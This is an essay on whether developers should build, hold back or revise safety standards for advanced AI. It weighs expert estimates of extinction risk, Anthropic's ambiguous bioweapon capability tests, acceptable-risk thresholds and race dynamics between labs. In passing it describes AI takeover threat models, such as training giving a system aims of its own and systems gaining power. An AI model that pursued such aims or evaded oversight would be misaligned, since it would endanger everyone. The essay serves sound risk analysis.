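# Whether to build advanced AI, hold back or revise the safety standard when it is unclear which premise is wrong

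## The argument against building and three ways to reject it

Advanced AI is a loose name for AI systems that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build them. Some researchers think nobody should, at least until the developer can show that the system is safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, takes this view in *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business daily Handelsblatt. He says artificial general intelligence should be allowed to exist only once it is clear how to make it safe, in a way that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts, and that the companies have to supply the proof. He concedes that "safe" is hard to define for AI, though fairly easy to define for an aircraft.

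Suppose nobody can supply such a proof before the systems can be built. Some people conclude that the systems must not be built. Others conclude that the fear is exaggerated, that the demand for proof is too strict, or that somebody will build the systems whatever anyone else decides. Developers and governments have to act before this disagreement is settled, and many of the people involved are unsure who is right.

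### The argument

A standard, in what follows, is a written safety requirement that a developer must satisfy before it trains or launches a particular system. The case against building then has four premises:

1. Building without meeting the standard carries a high chance of irreversible catastrophe (the risk estimate).
2. Nobody may build at that level of risk (the bar).
3. Not building is a real option (restraint).
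4. Nobody can meet the standard in time.

So nobody should build the system.

If nobody can meet the standard in time, anyone who builds now does so without meeting it. Given the risk estimate, they run a high chance of irreversible catastrophe, which the standard forbids. The list includes restraint because advice is only useful if somebody can follow it. If the system will exist whatever any one developer does, "don't build it" may achieve nothing, and the question becomes who builds it and how carefully. Restraint therefore has to mean that a company holds back in a way that also keeps everyone else from building.

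A person who grants (4) and still wants to build has to reject one of the other three. They can say that the danger is smaller than claimed, that it is as large as claimed but worth accepting, or that it is unacceptable but nobody can stop development. Heads of AI companies come close to this last reply in public. Russell recounts in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but only if everyone else does. Strictly, they are denying that one company can achieve restraint alone, and they apparently still consider a joint stop a real option.

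In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne similarly sort replies to a different argument by the premise each one rejects. They consider the nearly reverse argument that safety measures are harmful, because a system that fails later will be more powerful when it fails. They compare this to giving chalk to a rock climber who is bound to fall, which only helps her fall from higher up. Optimists deny that failure is certain, "mitigators" deny that a later failure must be worse, and "holists" deny that comparing first failures settles the matter. According to *AI Safety*, anyone who favours safety measures should be clear about which reply or combination of replies they rely on. It seems fair to ask the same of anyone who wants to build, since a feeling that the argument against building must go wrong somewhere is not yet a reply to it.

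The argument may also be sound. The three disputed premises can all be true together with (4), and one of them need not be false just because accepting the conclusion would mean giving up a lot.

People also hold versions of (4) that differ greatly in strength. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* presents an extreme version, in which aligning AI with human goals is impossible because too much would need checking. The argument requires only that the work take longer than the time left before somebody would otherwise launch. The discussion below assumes (4).

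### Security mindset and the complaint against it

Much of this dispute goes back to two fictional dialogues that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published in November 2017. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a computer security professional called Coral explains her trade to Amber, a philanthropist. Coral says many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which she calls ordinary paranoia. Security mindset, a term she takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, includes the rarer skill of guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

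Her example is a file of passwords. The ordinary paranoid encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else on the machine. If that seems weak, he hides a second key, then a third. But an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly gets past all of them at once, so the extra keys add very little. Someone with a security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form from which the machine itself cannot recover the original. This removes the assumption that nobody can read the file, which the ordinary paranoid was trying to defend, so it matters much less if someone does.

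Coral argues that even very unlikely faults justify this much effort. She imagines a program that takes one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 different inputs, of which 10^100 make it misbehave. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker might find one because he is looking for it. She adds that the search matters more than the attacker. Any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a system into states that its designers never imagined, so they have to work as if somebody will find every flaw.

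Yudkowsky then leaves the dialogue to apply this to AI. Someone had told him that an artificial general intelligence was unlikely to gain power very quickly. He answered that guessing the speed should not be the designer's job. In his view, a system that does harm if it improves fast is badly designed, however unlikely fast improvement is. He would rather measure the improvement and have the system suspend itself when the improvement exceeds a set amount, until a programmer has checked it.

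So a developer who met this kind of standard would not need to know whether the risk estimate was right. But a developer who falls short of it does not necessarily run a high risk, because an unchecked assumption can happen to be true. Coral claims that people without security mindset always fail at security once a system is at all complex, but that claim is about software under attack. We would need evidence to tell whether training an AI system puts its design under similar pressure. The security argument explains what it would take to be safe without guessing, but the "high chance" in premise (1) needs separate support.

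Early in the exchange, Amber asks Coral to be reasonable, since nobody gets everything they want. Coral answers with its best-known line, "You think you're negotiating with me, but you're really negotiating with Murphy's Law." She says she is only reporting what happens to people who don't follow the policy, not recommending it.

The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, sharpens the complaint. Amber has invested in a company that has raised a hundred million dollars to make drones that fly around poor countries buying and selling goods. Its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security after the prototype. Coral tells her that a secure version would need a co-founder with security mindset and at least two more years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls even that a very optimistic minimum. A faster method of careful work wouldn't help, since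 anyone with the same tools could leave out the care and go faster still. Premise (4) includes "in time" because a careful project that starts at the same time as a careless one will finish after it.

When Amber calls all this an unreasonably difficult requirement and asks Coral to back down a little, Coral refuses. She has already put the odds against the drones being secure at a million to one. Polite advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise another project's chance from 15% to about 47%. If Coral is right about the starting odds, meeting a standard relaxed "a little" would barely improve the drones' security.

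Coral argues that the world would be better off without the company if it cannot reach the standard, but she first checks how much damage a failure could do. She says that shipping first and fixing the bugs later is often the right decision for software that cannot destroy anything important. She then asks Amber whether the drones carry only a limited share of the firm's cash, whether the firm could repay every customer after a total loss, and whether anyone reconciles paper receipts each day. Amber says no to all three, and Coral concludes that the project should not exist because the standard is unreachable and nobody has limited the potential damage.

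Amber makes all three of the builder's replies. She disputes the risk estimate by questioning how likely an exotic attack is, the safety standard by asking Coral to be reasonable, and the call for restraint by saying that Mr. Topaz certainly won't stop. She also tries a fourth reply, that she can hardly win if everything Coral says is true, so perhaps she should plan as if it were false. Coral allows that a person might do this once in a lifetime, but says that anyone who makes a habit of it will soon be planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. Yudkowsky wrote both parts and chose to have Amber lose, and the dialogues contain no evidence that AI systems fail the way password files do. But they are an early and unusually complete record of these replies.

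Five years later, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) took up the part of the reply about stopping. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, caricatures a conversation among people who spend 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superhuman AI and give up because it is too hard. When somebody asks whether they should then try to stop the dangerous kind, they answer that coordinating so many people would be delusional. Grace objects to the double standard, since nobody has shown that stopping is harder than the engineering they had been willing to attempt. Slowing down, as she uses the term, includes halting whole categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, which for some systems might mean forever. She does not claim to know that slowing down would be wise, but her first-pass answer to whether anyone should try is a strong "probably".

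### Building, holding back and revising

A developer that cannot meet its standard has three options. It can build, meaning it trains or launches the system anyway. It can hold back, leaving the system unbuilt for now and the standard unchanged. Or it can revise the standard, replacing the requirement with another and building only if the system meets the new one.

Revising is easy to confuse with the other two. A discussion under a forum essay helps to separate them. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues that calling an AI model safe means nothing until somebody has said what would count as unsafe. One commenter replied that if the same metal rod were fitted to the same car in two worlds, one with a safety standard for such rods and one without, the car would be equally safe in both. The commenter added that using the rod without a standard would still be dumb, because nobody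 would have grounds for trusting it.

The same holds when a developer rewrites a standard. The system will behave as it would have under the old wording, so the revision matters because of the launch it permits. If nobody launches anything, a board can restore the old text and the revision will have had no effect. After a launch, the company can withdraw the product but cannot undo what the product has already done, which might include damage nobody can repair if the risk estimate is right.

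That leaves room for good revisions. A requirement may measure the wrong thing, and replacing it with one that tracks the danger better makes everyone safer, even if the new one is easier to pass. But a developer can also pick the new requirement because the system at hand happens to pass it, and then revising is effectively the same as building anyway. Another commenter in the thread would have dropped standards altogether, arguing that they are impossible for AI and also unnecessary, since firms in other fields of engineering have standards and still drift into failure. The essay's author replied that this would show that standards are insufficient, not that they are unnecessary. The reply looks right, and the commenter then granted that standards work like checklists, which reliably reduce the number of incidents.

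### Choosing while unsure

Someone who has to pick one of these acts without knowing which premise is wrong, or whether any is, can use the usual tools for reasoning with partial belief, credence and expected loss. A person's credence in a claim is how probable they take it to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). An option's expected loss is the loss in each possible case multiplied by the credence in that case, summed over all the cases.

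Suppose a woman is twenty minutes into a drive when she wonders whether she left the iron on. Her credence that it is on and will burn down her £300,000 house is 0.001. Going back would cost her about £40 in petrol and lost time. Her expected loss is 0.001 × £300,000, or £300, if she drives on, and about £40 if she goes back and arrives in time to prevent a fire. So she should turn round, although she is 99.9% confident that nothing is wrong. But a huge possible loss does not always justify turning round. If her credence were one in 100,000, the expected loss of driving on would be £3, and she should keep going.

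Someone can think each premise of the argument against building is probably true and still think the argument probably fails. Suppose they give the risk estimate, the bar and restraint a credence of 0.7 each, and suppose for simplicity that the three are independent. Their credence that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. They think the argument fails, by odds of nearly two to one, but they couldn't say which premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues allow for such people in a footnote, where they mention replies that combine a non-negligible credence in several answers. It would be rash to build just because the argument probably fails, since the harm from building depends heavily on which premise is false.

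A developer cannot put off choosing until the dispute is settled, because whatever it does in the meantime is already a choice. The driver has the same problem. While she tries to remember whether she turned off the iron, she is either getting further from the house or sitting in a lay-by, and both have drawbacks. If the developer leaves the system unbuilt until the experts agree, it is holding back, and if it goes on training the system while they argue, it is building. Grace proposes holding back on these terms, as something to do while it is still unclear how dangerous the machines are. There is no date by which that will become clear. The clearest confirmation of the risk estimate would be the catastrophe itself, and how much risk people ought to accept cannot be settled by measurement. A developer that promises to decide once the question is settled still has to say whether it will keep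 training the system until then.

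## How the risk estimate or the bar could be wrong

People who want to build often dispute the risk estimate and the bar at the same time. It helps to ask which objection they are relying on, because the two would be refuted in different ways.

Two sides disagree about the risk estimate if a good enough measurement would end their disagreement. They disagree about the bar if no measurement would end it and one of them would have to change what they value. The measurement doesn't have to be possible in practice. Nobody can launch the same system on a thousand Earths and count the disasters, but if one person expects five disasters and another expects five hundred, they still disagree about a fact. If both expect fifty and only one of them would launch, they disagree about the bar.

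A complaint that seems to be about the bar may really be about the risk estimate, or the reverse. A realistic example is a standard that demands extreme protection against theft before a company may train a certain model. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the third version of its safety policy, RAND, an American research institute, has described a level of security that would stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers, and says that nobody can reach it at present. Now suppose researchers find that theft adds almost nothing to the danger, perhaps because thieves could not afford to run the model. The company will say that the standard was too strict, which sounds like a complaint about the bar. But nobody has changed their mind about how much risk to accept. The error was in the risk estimate, which wrongly put a high chance of catastrophe on training the model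 without the protection.

The rule that the builder must prove its system safe, which is roughly what Russell asks for, misleads in the other direction, because it belongs to the bar but sounds like a matter of evidence. Two regulators could read the same file and agree on everything in it, including that it is inconclusive. One might still refuse permission because the company has not proved safety, while the other grants it because nobody has proved danger. They would disagree about whether it is worse to block a harmless system or to let a dangerous one through. A perfect measurement of the risk would settle the case, but only by making the rule unnecessary. It would not show which regulator had been right to decide as they did without that measurement.

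### What experts say about the risk

The closest anyone has come so far to measuring the risk is asking people who ought to know. The biggest recent attempt is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of a survey that began in 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% answered, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026.

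In the best-known question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

A newer set of forecasts separates slow progress from fast. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a standing panel of AI experts answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, along with members of the public and "superforecasters", people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The catastrophe in question was that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one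 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert gave these chances:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Risk estimates rise sharply when the definition of catastrophe is weaker, so a headline that says "experts expect catastrophe" could refer to very different outcomes. In the same panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously, see their peers' reasoning and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic by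 2030 under business as usual. The study counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which is a lower threshold than the one in the table. When the experts assumed pragmatic countermeasures, they still put five risks above 10%.

The most recent poll is small and contains no probability estimates. Cybernews, a technology outlet, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

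Individuals differ far more than the medians suggest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked on the question together. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the 0.12% given by the sceptical group, who were mostly superforecasters.

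A gap like that is good evidence that neither knowledge of the subject nor skill at forecasting determines the estimate. It isn't evidence that the truth lies in the middle, or that the risk is small. The middle itself depends on the method of averaging. Someone who trusts the two groups equally gets about 10% from the ordinary average, but about 1.5% from multiplying the two figures and taking the square root, another common way of pooling forecasts. For expected loss, the ordinary average is the natural choice, because 50% credence in a 20% risk contributes ten percentage points, however small the other group's figure is. For the same reason, the AI Impacts mean of 18.3% deserves as much attention as the median, which would stay at 10% even if every researcher above it had answered 90%.

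There are other reasons to hold these numbers loosely:

- **Who answers.** *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard. Before the event the mean answer was 50.5%, against 16.2% in the 2023 survey of researchers. The audience had chosen to come, and the wording differed a little. The AI Impacts sample has a bias of its own, as Portfolio notes, since staff of the leading AI companies publish less and less at the venues from which it drew its addresses.
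- **How the question runs.** The same researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but even odds of automating every occupation only by 2098. Those two questions sound nearly the same.
- **No track record.** *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that no expert has a record of predicting this kind of event, so nobody can check whose 10% means 10%.

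Estimates of the risk can agree closely without being reliable, because they may draw on the same sources. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The paper warns that these are not independent judgments, because the models probably repeat what is in their training data, including published polls of experts. People who have read the same polls may also be partly repeating them.

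Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* attacks the 2023 round and relays the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That preoccupation may well be a distraction, but this doesn't settle whether 10% is too high. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, but a person can worry mostly about other things and still put the chance of disaster at 10%.

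The bigger problem for the argument against building is that most of these questions are not about its premise. Premise (1) concerns the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds without meeting the standard. AI Impacts asked for the overall chance, which includes futures where governments step in or engineers solve the problem. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will build without meeting the standard, and no danger otherwise. If she answers 10% overall, her figure for premise (1) is 20%. The split into slow and rapid progress comes closer to premise (1), but rapid progress is not the same as unsafe progress.

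We also can't infer much about the bar from the answers. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Many people in that sample evidently saw a real chance of disaster and did not want to slow down. The survey doesn't show whether they thought slowing down wouldn't help or thought the risk was worth taking.

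### Tests that show neither high nor low risk

Anthropic tried to use tests of its models, rather than opinions, to judge the risk from biological weapons. Its 2023 policy named capability levels, such as being able to help somebody make dangerous weapons, and tied each to stricter safeguards. The company expected to be able to tell when a model had reached one of these levels, but says they were far more ambiguous than it had thought.

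Anthropic says its models now know enough biology to pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. Passing those tests is also not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". The term used here is "grey zone", which means that a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.

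A test can be informative when a model fails it and nearly useless when the model passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts with a 10% credence that its model would let an amateur make a weapon. A model that dangerous would certainly pass the quick tests, but a model that has only learned textbook material would also pass them four times out of five. After a pass, the developer's credence should rise only to about 12%, whereas a fail would have dropped it to zero. The quick tests therefore gave real reassurance while models were weak enough to fail them, but almost no information either way once models had improved enough to pass.

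The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. On the same grey-zone evidence, a developer has to hold back if it must prove safety, but can go ahead if others must prove danger. Anthropic chose caution in May 2025, when it switched on stricter safeguards without having established that the model needed them. It could do this because it could introduce them alone and at reasonable cost. The company also says that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. That seems a serious problem for restraint, because the people who must agree to stop will mostly see grey-zone evidence.

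### When the argument behind the estimate is flawed

Often somebody does have an argument for a definite number. Even then the number is only as good as the argument, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out with a formula. Write X for "the catastrophe happens" and A for "the argument is sound". A report that concludes the risk is one in a million has really given P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. What the reader needs is P(X), the chance of catastrophe full stop:

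P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The report's figure of one in a million assumes that its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does. The case where the argument is sound adds 0.99 × 0.000001, or just under one in a million, to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

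A 1% chance that the report contains a flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The possibility of a flaw matters most when the claimed risk is very small. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recalls the physicist Michelangelo Mangano speaking of a chance below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole that destroys the Earth. Even if the chance of a flaw were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would be 10^-18, which is still tiny but 10^22 times Mangano's figure. Almost all of that risk would come from the possibility that his calculation is flawed.

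The same formula lowers very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note in passing. Suppose someone argues that building has a 95% chance of leading to catastrophe. A reader who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and puts the risk at 5% if it is, should estimate the risk at 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 50%.

Modest doubts can easily add up to one that large. Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its background theory, the adequacy of the model that applies the theory to the case, and the correctness of the calculation. For AI, the theory might be that training for success tends to give a system aims of its own. The model would then describe how one particular system would gain power, and the calculation would turn that description into a number. A reader who is 80% sure of the theory, 70% sure of the model given the theory, and 90% sure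 of the calculation given both should be about 50% sure of the whole (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504). Much of this reasoning cannot yet rest on direct measurement. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out a method for checking such reasoning on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that where uncertainty is extreme, support may have to come from structural and theoretical arguments.

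So anyone who doubts the argument for near-certain doom has good reason to lower their estimate, but how far they can lower it depends on P(X|not A). In the example above, a reader who became certain that the argument was flawed would still put the risk at 5%, because refuting an argument that the system is dangerous doesn't show that it is safe. To get down to one in a million, they would need separate reasons to think the system safe, and those could also be flawed.

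More arguments help if they are independent. Suppose two arguments each conclude that the risk is one in a million, and each has a separate 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the risk in that case is still 1%, the total risk falls from about one in 10,000 with one argument to about two in a million with both. But two safety arguments for the same AI system might share an assumption, such as that the system will behave after launch as it does in tests. If that assumption is false, both arguments fail.

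### How much risk is acceptable

Even if everyone agreed on the risk estimate, they would need a limit to compare it with. There are roughly two ways to get one.

One way to set the bar is to borrow a fixed limit from an industry that already manages deadly risks. Aviation authorities want failures that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. For frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, some critics of the companies propose a limit of one in a million on the chance that a new system takes over or causes extinction, with independent evaluators checking the figure. The best argument for such a low limit is that everyone alive would bear the risk. A company that found a 1% chance that its safety measures would fail might think it had done well, but it would be risking billions of people's lives without their consent.

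*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), an article on the Delphi study in the Australian trade publication IDM, reports a far looser limit. It says that many risk-governance frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable", and that such a level would normally make countermeasures mandatory. People who disagree about almost everything else could accept this limit, and applying it doesn't require a precise estimate. By the experts' ratings, 18 AI risks already exceed it. But it is a threshold for emergencies. Calling a 10% risk intolerable does not imply that 9% is acceptable, and the frameworks were not necessarily written with extinction in mind.

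Borrowed limits also use units that don't match. If developers launched 50 frontier systems a year for ten years, each with a one-in-a-million risk, the total risk would be about one in 2,000. The aviation figure is per hour, for an airliner carrying a few hundred people. Scaling it down in proportion to eight billion deaths would give a limit below 10^-16 per hour, and by Ord and colleagues' formula, no safety argument could support a limit that low. The aviation figure also comes from an industry that can count its failures over millions of flights.

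The other way is to derive the limit from what is at stake. For the driver who wondered about her iron, going back cost £40 and the house was worth £300,000, so she should have turned round if she thought the chance of losing the house was above 40/300,000, or one in 7,500. For building advanced AI, let B be the gain over not building if all goes well, and L the loss compared with not building if catastrophe follows. Building has a positive expected value only if the chance of catastrophe is below B/(B + L).

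Any fixed limit can therefore be translated into a claim about value. A limit of one in a million implies that catastrophe is about a million times as bad as success is good. A limit of 1% implies a ratio of 99, and 10% a ratio of nine. So a researcher who accepts the 10% median as the risk of building, and still favours building on grounds of expected value, must think that the end of human control would be less than nine times as bad as a good outcome would be good. Someone might think that, since the ratio depends heavily on whether one counts future generations, and moral views differ on this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, working from benefits to people now alive, has derived acceptable risks far above anything an aviation authority would allow.

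The best argument for a limit of this kind is that it takes into account what is lost by not building. A fixed limit ignores the patients a medical discovery would have saved, however many there are. But a limit of this kind relies on an overall sum, which hides that the people who gain may not be the people who bear the loss. It can also be wrong for a factual reason. If weaker and safer systems turn out to deliver most of the promised discoveries, B shrinks and so does the acceptable risk, even though nobody's values have changed. The test from the start of this section therefore has to be applied to each input separately. Measurement can settle how many patients a system would save, but not how many saved patients would justify a given risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask its panel about the benefits of AI in its next round, which may help with the first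 question.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the greater the possible harm, the smaller the probability that should make us act. Its example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, had warned against the launch. One objection is that the engineers had proper probabilities and AI critics don't. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the difference is one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people have to work with rough judgments when doing nothing is itself a choice. Another objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything, because someone can always claim an enormous enough harm. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger gets money by promising an impossibly large reward. The reply is that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are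 far from tiny. This has some support, since even the sceptics' 0.12% is 1,200 times the proposed limit of one in a million, although their figure covers all AI up to 2100 and the limit covers a single system.

However, it is hard to show that a system meets a very low limit. If the limit is one in a million, the chance of a flaw in the developer's argument, multiplied by the risk if there is one, must also be below one in a million. Barrett and colleagues describe a "massive increase in rigour and evidence" between everyday reliability and the reliability of aviation. A developer might therefore have a system that is safe enough but be unable to show it in time, so the choice of bar partly decides whether premise (4) is true. A limit can be set at the right level even if nobody can yet show that they meet it. Builders may cite this difficulty as proof that the bar is wrong, but if the level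 is right, their objection is to having to prove safety.

### Doubts that arrive when the standard starts to bind

Critics of the companies are suspicious that nobody seems to question the risk estimate or the bar until the standard is about to stop a launch. Anthropic, for example, published its account of the grey zone in the same announcement that changed its policy.

The timing doesn't show that the doubts are false. Anthropic could find its biology tests inconclusive only once it had models that passed them. Its original policy left the safeguards for the most capable models largely undefined because the company hoped to specify them once it knew more, so their full difficulty became clear only later. Disagreement about the estimate also predates the current pressure. In 2023 the researchers' mean answer was already more than three times their median, so some answers must have been far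 above the rest.

When someone raises a doubt affects how far we should trust them if we can't check their reasons. The company that wants to launch a new system holds much of the evidence about it. If a finding of "dangerous" would halt the company's work but "unclear" would not, even honest staff have a strong incentive to find the evidence unclear. Outsiders should therefore give "unclear" less weight when it comes from them than when it comes from someone with no stake in the result.

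People who doubt the risk estimate can name in advance the measurement that would change their minds, and people who doubt the bar can commit to a new limit before they know whether their system passes. Both should be as hard on reassuring arguments as on alarming ones. A developer that gives the case for catastrophe a 50% chance of being flawed, but treats its own safety case as certain, is using Ord and colleagues' formula only where it helps its own case. A critic who says the risk is too high, but would oppose building whatever the tests found, is defending a bar rather than an estimate and should say what that bar is.

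## When restraint is said to be impossible

Some people accept both the risk estimate and the safety standard but still want to build, because they think somebody will build the system anyway. They may mean that a developer who holds back alone changes nothing, that developers or their governments will never agree to hold back together, or that nobody could enforce such an agreement.

Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false. One fishing boat can't save a fishery by staying in port, but a quota that every boat obeys might. Two governments could have excellent ways to check on each other and still not want to sign an agreement. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone at once. They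 also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which suggests they did not think joint restraint was impossible.

Restraint in premise (3) means that nobody builds the system, so the premise isn't refuted by showing that a single company is powerless. Refuting it requires showing that no agreement is possible or that none would hold. But what a single company can achieve still matters a great deal to that company, because it has to choose before there is any agreement.

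### One developer acting alone

The case for building is at its best if only the first system matters, perhaps because the first one either causes the catastrophe or gives its owners the means to prevent later ones. Suppose that a developer who builds is sure to be first. The total risk is then its own risk. If it holds back, there is some chance, h, that its rivals hold back as well, in which case nobody builds and there is no catastrophe. Otherwise a rival builds, and everyone faces the rival's risk. So building lowers the total risk only if:

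own risk < (1 − h) × rival's risk

If a developer's system carries a 20% risk and its rival's carries 22%, the developer should build only if h, the chance that the rival would hold back if the developer did, is below about 9%. If the rival's risk is 40%, h has to be below 50%. A developer that justifies building by saying it is more careful than its rivals therefore also has to say how much more careful it is, and how likely they are to go ahead without it.

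The assumption that the developer will be first is generous. If it has only an even chance of beating a rival whose risk is 40%, building leads to a total risk of 30%, and h has to be below 25% for building to be the less risky choice. The developer is also estimating its own risk. If two companies each put their own risk at 20% and the other's at 40%, both may decide to build, and at least one of them is wrong. Even if building is the less risky choice, the developer still runs a 20% risk, which is 200,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that some critics of the companies propose.

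Much depends on h, which the developer cannot look up because it depends partly on what the developer does and says. A company that holds back in public gives its rivals less reason to hurry, and it can announce what they would have to do for it to keep holding back. If it builds, others have much less reason to hold back. Someone who says "they will build whatever I do" is assuming that h is zero, in which case even lowering the risk from 20.1% to 20% is enough to justify building. But that assumption is what the two sides disagree about. If two companies both make it, both will build, and each can then cite the other's decision as proof that it was right.

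The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they would stop if everyone else did. If they mean it, each is part of the other's reason for continuing. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Lord Hunt sees no sign that the companies can or will stop by themselves.

There is a little evidence about how rivals respond to restraint. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to slow down. He committed Anthropic to independent monitoring of its safety work without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI said it would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours that day, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

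Letting evaluators into the office is a small commitment, though, compared with leaving a model untrained. Anthropic made a bigger one on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it would delay pretraining its next flagship model (the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities) from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), smaller research projects continued in the meantime. OpenAI's leaders published a statement a few hours later, but it proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. So rivals do copy each other's small commitments, but their response to a long and burdensome halt is largely untested.

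There is also reason to expect h to fall. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez (2026) explains that a company that pauses for a month today lets competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, with thousands of copies running day and night, the same pause might put the company several months' worth of progress behind. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. A company that expects this will find it has more and more to lose by pausing alone, and some companies have written rules that let them relax their own standards when a rival does.

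### Five developers deciding separately

h can be low even if no rival is greedy or reckless. Suppose building would be a mistake, and five developers each study the evidence honestly and decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should build. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one builds is about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

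The unilateralist's curse, described by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, arises when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. The most optimistic person then decides for the whole group, and is also the one most likely to be too optimistic. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity. A developer who finds that four equally well-informed rivals have considered the same choice and held back should treat that as evidence against its own judgment.

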